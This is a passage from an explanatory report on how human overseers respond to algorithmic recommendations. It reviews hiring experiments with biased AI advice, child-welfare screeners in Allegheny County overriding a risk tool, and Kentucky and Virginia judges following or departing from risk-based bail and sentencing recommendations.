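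That is plausible, but the experiment cannot confirm it. Both the participants and the date had changed, so civil servants might have behaved this way before the scandal too. The earlier result might also have been a fluke. Even if the scandal was responsible, it could have worked in two ways. It taught civil servants that algorithms can discriminate, which fits the view that overseers lack knowledge. It also showed them that officials can get into serious trouble for discriminating, which changes their incentives.

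Professionals can also follow AI advice selectively for reasons unrelated to prejudice. In *'Just like I thought'*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen found that Dutch police officers trusted an AI's recommendations when these confirmed their professional judgement. Officers with good judgement are right to be suspicious of advice that contradicts it, but if people follow an AI only when they already agree with it, it will correct few of their mistakes.

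### Resistance without a warning

Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach's own experiment most closely resembles the Washington one. They asked 260 people to help choose the best applicants for two jobs, using scores that an algorithm had supposedly given each applicant. As in the Washington experiment, some participants got biased scores without being told. But participants could edit the scores and then ask for changes to the final selection.

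When asked directly, about 60% of participants given biased scores said they had not noticed the bias. Yet the group given biased scores changed more of them than the group whose algorithm was unbiased. People can evidently correct individual scores that look wrong without realising that the errors are all in the same direction.

Wilson and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that people rely less on an AI once they notice its bias, and they call teaching people to notice bias promising. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach instead describe lower reliance as leading people to notice the bias. Someone who checks each applicant and adjusts the scores has more opportunity to see a pattern. If that is right, training people to recognise bias may achieve little unless they also have a reason to check. The experiment did not assign anyone to check more or less, so it cannot show which causes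 the other. People with more negative attitudes towards the applicants were also less likely to notice the bias, which is worrying if an organisation counts on them to catch it.

*Applying XAI to an AI-based system for candidate management to mitigate bias* describes another German hiring experiment, in which the researchers expected an AI's support to help candidates of foreign origin. Participants without an AI already chose many of these candidates, and those who received recommendations tended to choose fewer. The researchers suggest algorithm aversion as the reason.

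### Why adherence differed so much

The Washington and Joint Research Centre experiments differed in at least six ways that could have affected adherence.

| | Washington | Joint Research Centre |
|---|---|---|
| Overseers | Members of the public | HR and banking professionals |
| Candidates | Four with closely matched CVs | Pairs who could differ in age, education, income and interview score |
| Time | Four minutes per shortlist | No limit described |
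| Overseers' pay | A flat $8.65 | Depended on how the chosen applicant performed |
| Disclosure of bias | None | A warning, plus visible grades for gender and nationality |
| Form of advice | A tick or a cross | A grade for each characteristic and an overall grade |

Neither research team varied any of these conditions while holding the rest constant. Wilson and colleagues can separate the effects of the bias's strength and direction, the kind of job and the timing of the implicit association test. Gaudeul and colleagues can separate the effects of having no AI, a fair one or a generic one. Comparing the two experiments therefore cannot show which condition was responsible, though other evidence makes some explanations more likely than others.

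*The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2023) came closer to isolating the effect of disclosure. Lay participants predicted whether ten loan applicants would repay on time, with advice from a model that the researchers had biased against women. They then learnt that the model favoured one group and judged ten more applicants. Some participants could see each applicant's gender, while others saw only the applicant's university, and the model marked down applicants from women's colleges.

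When gender was on the screen, disclosure did not change how fair participants thought the model was, since many had already recognised the bias. When the bias worked through universities, disclosure led participants to recognise the unfairness more often and make more favourable predictions for the disadvantaged group, but only if they also learnt which universities were linked to women or saw an explanation of the model's predictions. An explanation without disclosure led people to agree more with the model's bias, whether or not they had noticed it.

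Everyone learnt of the bias between the two rounds, so some of this change may have come from practice. The disclosure was also the first mention of fairness, so participants may have guessed what the researchers hoped to see. Still, Goyal and colleagues' findings fit the Joint Research Centre's, where the bias was also easy to see and disclosure had no obvious effect. In the Washington study, the bias was hidden in a few ticks and crosses, so a warning might have made more difference. But ignorance of the bias cannot be enough to produce high adherence, because Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach's participants resisted biased scores without a warning.

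Wilson and colleagues gave participants four minutes, or about one minute for each qualified candidate, to imitate real CV screening. The time limit did not create bias by itself, because participants produced balanced shortlists under the same limit when they worked without an AI. It may have made the ticks more attractive as a shortcut. Kaya and Bogers's field evidence from Jobindex points in the same direction, since lists were fairer to women when recruiters deliberated more. However, those recruiters decided for themselves how much effort to make, so other differences between vacancies could explain the association.

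Hiring experience did not help predict the Washington participants' choices, but participants rated their own experience on a rough three-point scale. Professionals may trust their own judgement more than members of the public trust theirs. There is less reason to think that the Joint Research Centre's professionals had better judgement, since their choices were no better than random. If expertise made them less likely to follow the AI's recommendations, it probably did so by making them more confident.

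The Washington candidates were fictional, and participants earned the same whomever they chose, so they gained nothing by reading carefully. That would encourage them to follow the AI. The Joint Research Centre's overseers were deciding about real people's money, which may have made them take the choice more seriously. But their own pay favoured following the AI, so pay alone cannot explain the difference unless they did not realise that following the advice would earn them more.

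The most likely explanation seems to be that the candidates were about equally qualified, though nobody has tested this directly. The Washington participants had to leave out one of four similar men and could use the ticks to choose between them. Following the ticks did not make a shortlist worse, so the experiment cannot demonstrate overreliance. Each shortlist was defensible, and the discrimination was visible only when the shortlists were taken together.

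The German experiment with editable scores does not necessarily contradict this. Its participants also compared similar applicants and still corrected the algorithm, but the advice took a different form. An AI that picks two of four equally qualified applicants has to pass over the other two, so its choice looks normal. Different scores for two similar applicants look like a mistake, which an overseer can fix by changing a number.

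Researchers could test the idea by repeating the Washington study with the same ticks and time limit, but making one of the unrecommended candidates clearly better for half the participants. Warning half of each group about the bias would also test the effect of disclosure. If participants followed the AI's recommendations much less often only when a better candidate was available, overseers could be trusted to catch an AI's obvious errors but not its bias in close decisions. An employer with many similar applicants would then have to look for bias across all its decisions, because individual overseers would have no reason to object.

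## Child-welfare staff who overrode risk scores in Allegheny County

Staff at the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provide the best evidence from a real workplace that overseers can catch a tool's mistakes. When a software fault made the county's risk tool display wrong scores, staff followed the wrong scores less often than the correct ones. It is less clear that they corrected racial bias. They investigated Black and White families at more similar rates than the tool's scores alone would have produced, but frequent disagreement with the tool could have been enough to cause this.

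### How the tool scores a call

The county, which includes Pittsburgh, receives about 15,000 calls a year, according to *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021). State law requires it to investigate allegations of abuse. For the other calls, which mostly allege neglect, staff decide whether to send an investigator. An investigation can traumatize a family and may end with a court removing the child, but a missed case can end in a child's death.

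In August 2016 the county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. Its first version used two models that drew on county records, including earlier child-welfare cases, criminal history, benefits and use of public mental-health services. One model predicted whether a court would remove the child within two years if the county investigated. The other predicted whether someone would report the child again within two years if the county did not investigate. Each model gave every child on the call a score from 1 to 20, and staff saw only the highest score across both models and all the children.

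A call screener gathers information, forms a view of the case and then runs the risk-scoring tool. A supervisor reads the screener's recommendation and the score, then makes the final decision. Investigators never see the score. In the tool's first version, a removal score of 18 or more produced a "mandatory screen-in" label. A supervisor could still decline to investigate, but had to document the reasons.

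### When the scores were wrong

Until December 2017, some of the tool's live database queries returned zeros for families who had a record. Most displayed scores were correct or close, but a few were far off. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and examined decisions on 11,802 calls from before and after the county began using the tool.

Staff investigated 66% of the calls that displayed the mandatory label, but only 57% of those that displayed it by mistake. The 66% includes the mistaken labels, so the difference between correctly and mistakenly labelled calls was a little larger than nine points. Staff still followed most of the mistaken labels, which was probably reasonable in some cases, since a family whose correct score was 17 might well need a visit.

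Staff were better at catching scores that were too low than scores that were too high. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those that should have had a higher score and about 30% of the rest. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of the families they visited whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others. This is good evidence that staff recognised real problems, because it doesn't depend on the tool's corrected score being right. Staff showed no such skill with scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale. They may have had a stronger reason to look for missed danger than for false alarms.

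Staff took some account of the tool. Before it was introduced, they investigated 58% of the calls that would have received the mandatory label, and afterwards they investigated 71%. The overall investigation rate stayed at about 45%, so they were choosing different families to investigate.

However, the fault was easier to catch than bias, because a screener who opened a family's file could see any record the tool had overlooked. If the records themselves reflect years of closer attention to Black families, the score will be consistent with the file, and no single case will look wrong to the screener.

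### The racial gap

Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, compared staff decisions with those the tool's scores alone would have produced. The county never relied on scores alone, so the researchers assumed that every child who scored 15 or more would be investigated. They reported a gap in investigation rates between Black and White children of 20 percentage points for the tool alone and 9 for staff.

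The county then told the researchers that the data contained errors and sent a new set. In *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the work with the new data and got these results.

| | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool (January 2015 to July 2016) | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
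| Staff with the tool (August 2016 to May 2018) | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Tool alone over the same period (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

The main finding still held, since the staff's gap was still less than half the tool's. But the staff's gap had been almost as small before they had a tool to correct. The comparison is also less even than in the original data, where relying on the tool alone would have led to investigations of a similar share of children as the staff investigated. In the new data, relying on the tool alone would have led to investigations of about 59% of Black and White children combined, while staff investigated about 47%.

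Staff who override a tool's recommendations can shrink a racial gap without correcting any bias. Suppose a tool flags 68% of Black children and 50% of White children, and staff investigate 70% of flagged children and 30% of the rest, regardless of race. They will investigate 57% of Black children and 50% of White children, so the gap falls from 18 percentage points to 7. The gap would shrink by the same amount if staff chose at random which recommendations to override.

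Cheng and colleagues emphasise that staff declined to investigate 22.3% of all Black children and 17.6% of all White children when the tool's score alone would have led to an investigation. But the tool gave high scores to a much larger share of Black children. Among children who scored 15 or more, staff declined to investigate 31% of Black children and 35% of White children. Among those with lower scores, they investigated about 45% of Black children and 40% of White children. These figures come from the original data, and Black children within each band may have had higher scores or been the subject of more serious allegations. Still, the figures don't suggest that staff were making a special allowance for Black families whom the tool had scored too high.

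### What staff said they were doing

In July 2021 the researchers watched and interviewed nine call screeners and four supervisors. Staff said they weighed the score against everything else they knew. One screener wanted to close a call with a score of 20 because the child was already in custody, so a visit would achieve nothing. Another recommended investigating a family with a score of 11 because the caller alleged drug use, some of the children were young, and there were concerns about truancy and untreated dental problems.

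Nine of the 13 staff thought the tool scored families too high if they had long public records and too low if they had little contact with public services. One gave the example of people who can afford private therapists. Black families tend to have more contact with public agencies, so staff who discounted old records could have narrowed the racial gap without thinking about race. One supervisor called the narrower gap "not the intention, just the outcome." Five screeners, however, said they took into account that people report Black families too readily.

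This is a plausible explanation, but the interviews cannot establish it. They took place at least three years after the decisions, when staff were using a later version of the tool, and the researchers showed staff the racial figures before asking them about fairness. Staff may also have been partly wrong about the tool. According to the county, receiving benefits was associated with a lower score for 45% of families, compared with similar families who received none.

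### Caseworkers' discussions in Colorado

In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed word-for-word transcripts from another county (Douglas County, Colorado). The transcripts covered 41 meetings in which caseworkers made decisions about 207 reports of maltreatment. The county had randomly assigned teams to see a risk score or not. Teams with access discussed each report before looking up the score, a number from 1 to 20 that predicted removal within two years.

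Caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores and ignored those in the middle. One called a 12 "a very neutral number" and another called mid-range scores "useless". The screen also showed the percentages of children removed at each score, which could have made a 12 meaningful, but nobody discussed the percentages.

Caseworkers accepted the score without question when it matched their decision. If it didn't, they usually kept their decision and explained the score away. They said the tool relied too much on a family's history, gave too much weight to particular risks such as alcohol, or lacked context. One team closed a report with a score of 19 because the county had already investigated the old concerns behind it. The researchers found only two cases in which a score changed the outcome. In both, the team decided not to close the report because the score was high (16 in one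 case and 20 in the other).

Some of these explanations were sound, because the tool had no information about the current allegation. Others rested on guesses about how the tool worked. Caseworkers expected parents' criminal records to raise the score, but the tool did not use them. This looks like the same selective adherence to professional judgement found among the Dutch police officers.

The same designers worked on the tools in Allegheny County and Douglas County, Colorado, and staff in both places form a view before they see the score, so Allegheny's staff may have reasoned much as Douglas County's did. But the Allegheny tool clearly changed decisions, whereas Eiermann and colleagues found no significant association between scores and decisions in Douglas County. One possible reason is that Douglas County staff never had to justify departing from a score. The Douglas County tool was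 also new, and teams there decided by consensus, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of Allegheny's approval rule.

### Later findings on disparity

Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, asked whether staff treated Black and White families more equally with the tool than without it. They examined 79,725 Allegheny calls from 2010 to 2019 that staff were free to close. Before the tool, staff were about 11 percentage points more likely to investigate a call involving a Black child than one involving a White child. The researchers estimate that the tool cut this gap by 3.3 points.

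The effect was largest for scores of 18 to 20, where the gap fell by 6 points, or about 65%. Most of these calls go to investigation unless a supervisor approves an exception. This rule seems to have narrowed the gap by making overrides harder, perhaps because staff had previously closed too many high-risk calls about White children. Staff discretion alone therefore may not explain the fairer results. Staff may well have produced a smaller gap than the tool would have alone, while still needing the tool to reduce the gap in their own decisions.

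These findings warrant caution. The overall gap fell sharply when the tool was introduced but later rebounded, although it stayed lower among high-risk calls. The new process covered every call that staff were free to close, so the researchers had no unaffected group to compare screening decisions with. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan disclose that they also built the tool under contract to the county.

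Two studies from elsewhere are consistent with this. *Better Together* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), a field experiment at another agency, found that access to scores reduced the racial gap in investigations among low-risk children, though few children there were Black. Across 121 counties in eight states, Eiermann (2024) found that risk tools reduced confirmed maltreatment among investigated children by about 1%, mainly among Black and Hispanic children and those at relatively low risk. Bail judges in Kentucky, by contrast, overrode their tool in ways that widened the racial gap.

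### Whether decisions became more accurate

Staff could have narrowed the gap while investigating the wrong families. Cheng and colleagues first reported that the tool alone would have been right for 51.0% of children and staff for 46.5%. With the new data, the figures were 48.4% for the tool and 50.4% for staff, and Stapleton and colleagues said they could no longer draw a clear conclusion. The measure counted an investigation as correct if a court removed the child within two years or someone reported the child again within two months. But an investigation makes removal more likely, and staff said they were looking for immediate dangers, such as an empty fridge, not predicting what would happen in two years.

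Rittenhouse and colleagues found that staff made fewer mistakes of both kinds once they had the tool. The table shows each kind of mistake as a share of all calls in the group.

| | Black children, before and after | White children, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Staff closed the call, but a child entered foster care within six months | 3.0% and 2.7% | 1.5% and 1.2% |
| Staff investigated, but no child entered foster care within six months | 42.8% and 41.2% | 37.0% and 35.6% |

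Decisions improved somewhat for both groups, but the error disparity hardly changed. Calls involving Black children were still about 1.5 percentage points more likely to end in a missed case and almost 6 percentage points more likely to end in an investigation without a removal. The second figure overstates the mistakes, because some families benefit from an investigation even if the child stays at home.

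### What made overriding possible

De-Arteaga and colleagues think that staff caught wrong scores partly because they could hear the allegation and had the access and time to look up the family's records themselves. Someone who saw only the score would have had no basis for questioning it. Staff had also learnt to make these decisions before the tool existed.

Staff had more time than participants in the Washington CV experiment, but still not much. In *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) watched two Allegheny supervisors make 14 decisions in an hour and a half, about six minutes each, using files that screeners had already prepared. The Colorado teams spent an average of 12 minutes on each report.

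The approval rule was also fairly easy to satisfy because a supervisor reviewed every call anyway. An exception to the mandatory label meant extra paperwork but did not require another person to review the case. Screeners had less influence, and one told Cheng and colleagues, "I have very limited power". Kawakami and colleagues found that organisational pressures and incentives affected how much staff relied on the tool.

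No one varied these conditions separately, so it is impossible to say which mattered most. Allegheny's staff had relevant knowledge and the time and authority to use it, so their success fits both the knowledge and the incentive explanations. Comparing calls scored just below and just above the mandatory cut-off would help, because the families would be similar but only some of the decisions would need special approval.

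### The tool today

In November 2018, the county replaced the version that De-Arteaga, Cheng and their colleagues studied. The update dropped benefits data and added birth records, and the tool now predicts only removal from home. In a paper accepted in May 2026, Rittenhouse and colleagues say that the tool is still in use and that its most recent version, the third, dates from July 2019.

Calls that score above 17 and involve a child aged 16 or under now display a "High Risk Protocol" label without a number, so staff cannot tell a borderline case from an extreme one. A similar label recommends closing some low-risk calls, but staff can investigate these without a supervisor's approval. The workforce is also changing, and De-Arteaga and colleagues question whether people who have always had a score would catch wrong ones as well as the staff of 2016 and 2017, who had experience of judging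 calls unaided.

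## Bail judges in Kentucky and the cost of departing from a recommendation

In Allegheny County, staff received new information and new rules at the same time, so it is hard to tell which changed their decisions. In Kentucky, by contrast, judges had used risk ratings for years before the state began recommending decisions based on them. After it did, judges made lenient decisions in borderline cases 30 to 40% more often, although their information had hardly changed. This is good evidence that a recommendation can change decisions without giving overseers new information, possibly by protecting them from blame. But evidence from judicial elections suggests that raising the stakes for overseers doesn't necessarily improve their decisions.

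### Bail by telephone

*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) studies Kentucky bail decisions from March 2011 to June 2013. Within 24 hours of a defendant's arrival in jail, a pretrial officer, who worked for the court, phoned a judge and described the defendant and the alleged offence. The judge then took a few minutes to decide whether to require money bail, a sum the defendant must post to leave jail before trial. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes a Kentucky man who spent 83 days in jail in 2018 because he could not pay $7,500.

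The officer also calculated a risk score from 12 yes-or-no questions. A pending case added seven points, for example, and having no verified local address added two. The total, from 0 to 24, predicted whether the defendant would miss court or be arrested again. Judges heard only whether the risk was low (0 to 5 points), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 or more), not the total.

In June 2011 a new state law recommended that judges not require money bail for low- or moderate-risk defendants. It made no recommendation about high-risk defendants. Judges could override the recommendation by giving the officer a reason as brief as "flight risk".

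About 90% of cases had a low or moderate rating, but before the law, judges had waived money bail in only 32% of cases. The legislature was therefore asking judges to be far more lenient than they had been. According to Albright, a recommendation that matched judges' existing habits would have covered only defendants with fewer than 4 points, rather than fewer than 14. The tool ranked defendants by risk, and legislators decided how much risk was acceptable.

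### The liability explanation

Kentucky's recommendation followed automatically from the risk rating, so a judge who had already heard "moderate risk" learnt nothing more about the defendant from it. If recommendations matter only because they inform judges, Kentucky's should have had no effect. If they change what judges stand to lose, lenient decisions should have become more common for low- and moderate-risk defendants but not for high-risk ones.

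Albright's explanation starts from the fact that the public can see a judge's mistake when someone the judge released commits a crime, but nobody finds out when a judge jails someone who would have stayed out of trouble. Kentucky elects its judges, so they have reason to worry more about the mistakes that voters can see.

A recommendation of leniency can reduce the blame a judge faces for a visible mistake, because the judge can point out that the legislature advised leniency. Albright told McKay that "some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature". Suppose a judge thinks being blamed for a bad release is ten times as bad as requiring money bail. That judge will require money bail whenever the chance of misconduct is above 10%. If the recommendation halves the blame, the threshold rises to 20%. Defendants whose risk lies between 10% and 20% now avoid money bail, even though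 the judge's opinion of them has not changed.

The same reasoning predicts that a visible mistake will harm a judge more if it follows an override, because a judge who releases someone against advice has ignored a warning. Albright's evidence for this is anecdotal. For instance, a Milwaukee prosecutor faced calls for removal over a low bail that was inconsistent with the defendant's risk assessment, after the defendant committed a lethal crime. This prediction cannot be tested with Kentucky's law, which never recommended harsh treatment. Judges who overrode its recommendation did so by requiring money bail, which carries little risk of a visible mistake.

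This explanation does not require the recommendation to be right. A judge can point to biased advice as easily as to sound advice, as long as the public does not know about the bias. Albright cites a 2012 study of sentencing guidelines by Bushway, Owens and Piehl, which found that recommendations made too high or too low by calculation mistakes still affected judges' sentences.

### How much the recommendation changed

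Albright analysed more than 130,000 cases. Among low- and moderate-risk defendants, the share who avoided money bail rose from 31% to about 46%. High-risk defendants saw no similar rise. The increase appeared at every score from 0 to 13, as it should if the recommendation caused it.

But other things could have changed for lower-risk defendants at the same time, so Albright also compared defendants just below and just above the cut-offs. Someone with 13 points is almost as risky as someone with 14, but after June 2011 judges received a recommendation of leniency only for the defendant with 13. The table shows how much more often judges waived money bail just below each cut-off than just above it.

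| Cut-off | What changes there | Gap before the law | Gap after the law | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate to high risk | The rating and, after the law, the recommendation | 6.5 points | 12.7 points | 6.2 points |
| Low to moderate risk | The rating only | 7.9 points | 9.9 points | 2.0 points |

Before the law, judges already treated defendants just below the high-risk cut-off more leniently. These defendants had a better rating, and fewer of them had a previous felony conviction. Both differences remained after the law, so subtracting the earlier gap in leniency should remove their effect. That leaves a gap of 6.2 percentage points to attribute to the recommendation. Judges waived money bail for 16% of defendants with 14 points, so this is a relative increase of about 40%.

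The law also required judges to consider the risk rating, which had been optional, so some of the 6.2 points may come from judges who had not used the ratings before. Albright estimated how often judges had already used them by looking at the cut-off between low and moderate risk, where the rating changes but the recommendation does not. Judges responded to the rating there 80% as strongly before the law as after it, which suggests that they had already been using ratings in about 80% of cases. Allowing for the other 20% puts the recommendation's effect between 4.6 and 6.2 points, an increase of 30 to 40%.

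The lower figure depends heavily on the 80% estimate, which is rough because the data cover less than three months before the law. If judges had been using the ratings in only half of cases, the same calculation would allow an effect of about zero. That worst case is unlikely because it assumes that previous felony convictions had no influence on bail.

Albright's other check is more reassuring. About 7% of cases involved minor charges against people with no risk factors. A "low risk" rating could hardly have given judges new information about these defendants, but the share who avoided money bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

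### Other reasons for judges to follow the recommendation

These results suggest that the recommendation itself affected judges' decisions. They are weaker evidence that blame was the reason, because Albright did not directly measure how much blame judges expected.

Judges may have learned something about defendants' risk from the recommendation itself. A rating of "moderate risk" means that a defendant is riskier than someone rated low, but it does not show how likely misconduct is. When judges heard that the legislature wanted moderate-risk defendants released, they may have concluded that these defendants were less dangerous than they had thought. This explanation works less well for people with minor charges and no risk factors, whom judges presumably already considered safe.

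Judges may also have felt they should respect the legislature's wishes, whether or not anyone would blame them for a bad release. Or they may have disliked having to give a reason for an override. The reason took only a few words, but even that effort could matter when the whole decision took only minutes. In a shorter summary, Albright describes the results more broadly as consistent with a change in "the cost of certain decisions", which could include effort as well as blame.

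The law had about 110 sections, so another provision might have affected lower-risk defendants. One required police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offences, which would have changed the mix of people in jail. Albright excluded the cases that provision covered.

Judges in Virginia, which introduced risk scores for sentencing in the early 2000s, have described the pressure that Albright's model assumes. In interviews for *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019), many said that a judge faces worse consequences for releasing someone who reoffends than for jailing someone who would not have reoffended.

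Virginia used risk scores for sex offenders only to authorise longer sentences for those at high risk, but sentences for sex offenders fell overall. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that judges felt safer being lenient when a low score could protect them from political criticism. They call this the "Willie Horton hypothesis", after an offender who featured in political attack advertisements in the 1980s. Judges may instead have concluded that sex offenders were less dangerous than they had believed, but the scores only ranked offenders and did not measure anyone's likelihood of reoffending.

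Albright also cites a 2024 study by Hausman of US immigration detention, where release rates fell by 50% after the authorities removed recommendations to release people. This fits the liability explanation, but the authorities changed their risk predictions at the same time, so Hausman could not separate the two effects.

### Who benefited in Kentucky

An earlier version of *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) compared Black and White defendants, but the 2025 version leaves these results out. Before the law took effect, judges waived money bail about equally often for Black and White defendants at low or moderate risk. The recommendation then helped White defendants almost twice as much as Black defendants. The last two rows of the table are approximate because they add Albright's estimate of the recommendation's effect to the rate before the law.

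| Low- and moderate-risk defendants | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Avoided money bail before the law | 31.2% | 29.8% |
| Effect of the recommendation | +17.5 points | +9.4 points |
| Avoided money bail after the law | about 49% | about 39% |
| Judges overrode the recommendation | about 51% | about 61% |

Differences in risk explain little of this gap. Black defendants had higher scores on average, but White defendants also fared better than Black defendants with identical scores when those scores were low enough for the recommendation to apply. Overall, Black defendants were 9.3 percentage points less likely than White defendants to avoid money bail. The difference would have been 3.3 points if judges had always followed the recommendation and required money bail from everyone else.

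Most of the racial gap in how judges applied the recommendation seems to have come from differences between judges, rather than from individual judges treating Black and White defendants differently. When Albright let the law's effect vary by judge, the difference between Black and White defendants shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant. Letting it vary by county had a similar result. Stevenson's 2018 study of the law also found no change in disparities once it allowed courts to respond differently. Stevenson told The Intercept (2020) that judges took a moderate rating as low risk for White defendants but as "a signal of higher risk" for Black ones, but this describes the pattern across the state and not necessarily how each judge behaved.

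A racial gap in bail outcomes can arise even if every judge treats Black and White defendants identically. Suppose one county has 95 White defendants and 5 Black ones, and its judge waives money bail for half of each group. Another county has 50 of each, and its judge waives money bail for 35% of each group. Across the two counties, about 45% of White defendants avoid money bail, compared with 36% of Black defendants. Kentucky's counties differ in a similar way. In more than half of them, fewer than 5% of defendants are Black, while in a few the figure is above 30%.

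Judges with a higher share of Black defendants in their caseload responded less to the recommendation, by about 4 points for every additional 10 percentage points in that share. Albright suggests that the recommendation may have offered less political protection in racially mixed places, where the public might be quicker to criticise leniency. But these places also tend to be more urban, and the relationship was no longer statistically significant once Albright controlled for whether a county was rural. City judges may have responded less for reasons unrelated to race or blame.

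An audit of individual judges could easily miss this kind of disparity, because each judge's decisions might look fair. The state would have to compare adherence rates between counties to find it.

### When judges have other aims

Most of Kentucky's low- and moderate-risk defendants still had to post money bail after the law. In a 2018 brief for the American Constitution Society, Stevenson and Doleac calculated that following every recommendation would have raised the share of these defendants released before trial by 37 percentage points. The share rose by only 4 points, from 63% to 67%. This is much smaller than Albright's 15-point effect, partly because waiving bail does not raise the release rate when the defendant would have paid it and been released anyway.

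Virginia's judges also followed recommendations selectively. The state wanted to keep low-risk, nonviolent offenders out of jail and prison, so its sentencing guidelines recommended alternatives for those with risk scores below a cut-off. Offenders just below the cut-off were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those just above it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. But judges used the alternatives for fewer than half of the people recommended for them. Overall incarceration of nonviolent offenders did not fall, and Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell.

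Judges departed from the recommendations partly because they were reluctant to jail young people. Offenders under 23 had high risk scores because age is a strong predictor of crime, but courts have traditionally considered young people less to blame. Following every recommendation would have raised young offenders' chance of incarceration by 15 percentage points relative to older ones, but the actual increase was 4 points. Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude in the published version of *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* that full adherence would have reduced incarceration but lengthened young people's sentences.

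These overrides were not necessarily mistakes. A judge may agree that a 19-year-old is likely to reoffend and still think prison would be unjust. A study that counted only reoffending would classify this as poor oversight, even though the judge was correcting for something the tool was not designed to measure.

Overrides are harder to defend when they disadvantage Black offenders, as when Virginia judges were more lenient towards White offenders with high scores. Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the tool increased racial disparities across the state, but disparities grew in the courts where it had most influence. Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* also reports that when an AI recommended probation for low-risk offenders, judges refused it more often to Black offenders. Black offenders' jail terms were about a month longer on average than those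 of similar White offenders.

### Most judges made worse choices than the tool

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, tested whether overrides improved bail decisions in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. They compared misconduct rates for each judge and the tool at the same release rate, because a judge who releases more people will usually see more misconduct. If a judge released 70% of defendants, for example, they compared that judge's decisions with releasing the 70% whom the tool rated safest.

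Nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if released, so the researchers estimated this using the court's practice of assigning cases to judges more or less at random. Lenient judges released some defendants whom stricter judges would have jailed, and the outcomes of those releases give an idea of the risk posed by the defendants who were jailed.

On average, judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the tool when they overrode it, while the other 10% outperformed it on both accuracy and fairness. Nearly 70% of judges could have reduced misconduct by choosing at random which recommendations to override.

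The successful judges overrode the tool about as often as the others, and for defendants who looked similar in the court's data. They also had similar political affiliations and years of experience, although far fewer of them had worked in law enforcement. A court that monitored only how often judges overrode the tool could not have identified the successful ones.

The difference seems to lie in how judges used information that the tool did not have. In a survey, the less successful judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race, while the successful ones gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and whether a defendant could afford bail. The researchers suggest teaching the other judges to consider such factors, but they did not test this. The sample was also small, with only 62 judges according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) in *Man and Machine*.

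The finding supports the view that many overseers lack the skill to override well. It also makes the effect of incentives harder to predict, because if an organisation makes overrides easier, the 10% of judges who improve on the tool may do more good while the other 90% may do more harm.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also review the first randomised field trial of a risk tool in court, which covered 1,891 cases. Judges who received the tool's recommendations followed them 70% of the time but made about as many mistakes as judges who did not receive them. The reviewers see little evidence that judges rely too much on such tools. The 70% figure is weak support for this, because judges might have made many of the same decisions anyway. Virginia provides better support, since judges there appeared to use the scores less over time.

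### What elections changed

If fear of blame affects how judges use recommendations, the effect should be greatest when voters are paying attention. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, examined bail decisions around competitive partisan elections. Just before an election, judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards, and misconduct rates hardly changed.

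This fits the part of the liability explanation that could not be tested in Kentucky. Releasing someone against a recommendation is particularly dangerous for a judge about to face voters. However, judges who simply wanted to look tough on crime would also detain more high-risk defendants before an election, with or without a recommendation.

The result also helps to separate the effect of incentives from that of knowledge. Judges followed the tool's recommendations more often as an election approached, although an election gives them no new information about a defendant. If scrutiny had taught judges to use the tool better, some of the change should have lasted. If they had chosen more carefully whom to detain, misconduct should have fallen noticeably. Angelova and colleagues conclude that public scrutiny, at least in the form of competitive partisan elections, does not make judges use the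 tool more effectively.

In their study of overrides, Angelova and colleagues found that after a defendant on pretrial release was arrested for a serious violent crime, the less successful judges became much more likely to detain other, low-risk defendants. Misconduct did not detectably change after allowing for how many people the judges released. The researchers interpret the increase in detentions as an overreaction to a vivid event. Albright points out that it could also reflect fear of blame, since such a crime may draw attention to lenient judges.

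Elections are a poor way to improve oversight because voters mainly see mistaken releases, not mistaken detentions. If a tool rated Black defendants' risk too high, a judge would probably face no criticism for accepting the rating, but would be blamed for correcting it if a released defendant went on to do harm. Greater scrutiny from voters would therefore make judges less willing to correct the bias.

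Other forms of accountability might work better, since people in laboratory experiments tend to show less automation bias when they feel accountable. A court could review a random sample of each judge's decisions, including those that followed the recommendation, and check whether the facts supported them. None of these studies tested such a review, and reviewers would still need to be able to recognise a good reason for jailing or releasing a defendant.

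## Workplaces that make overriding costly

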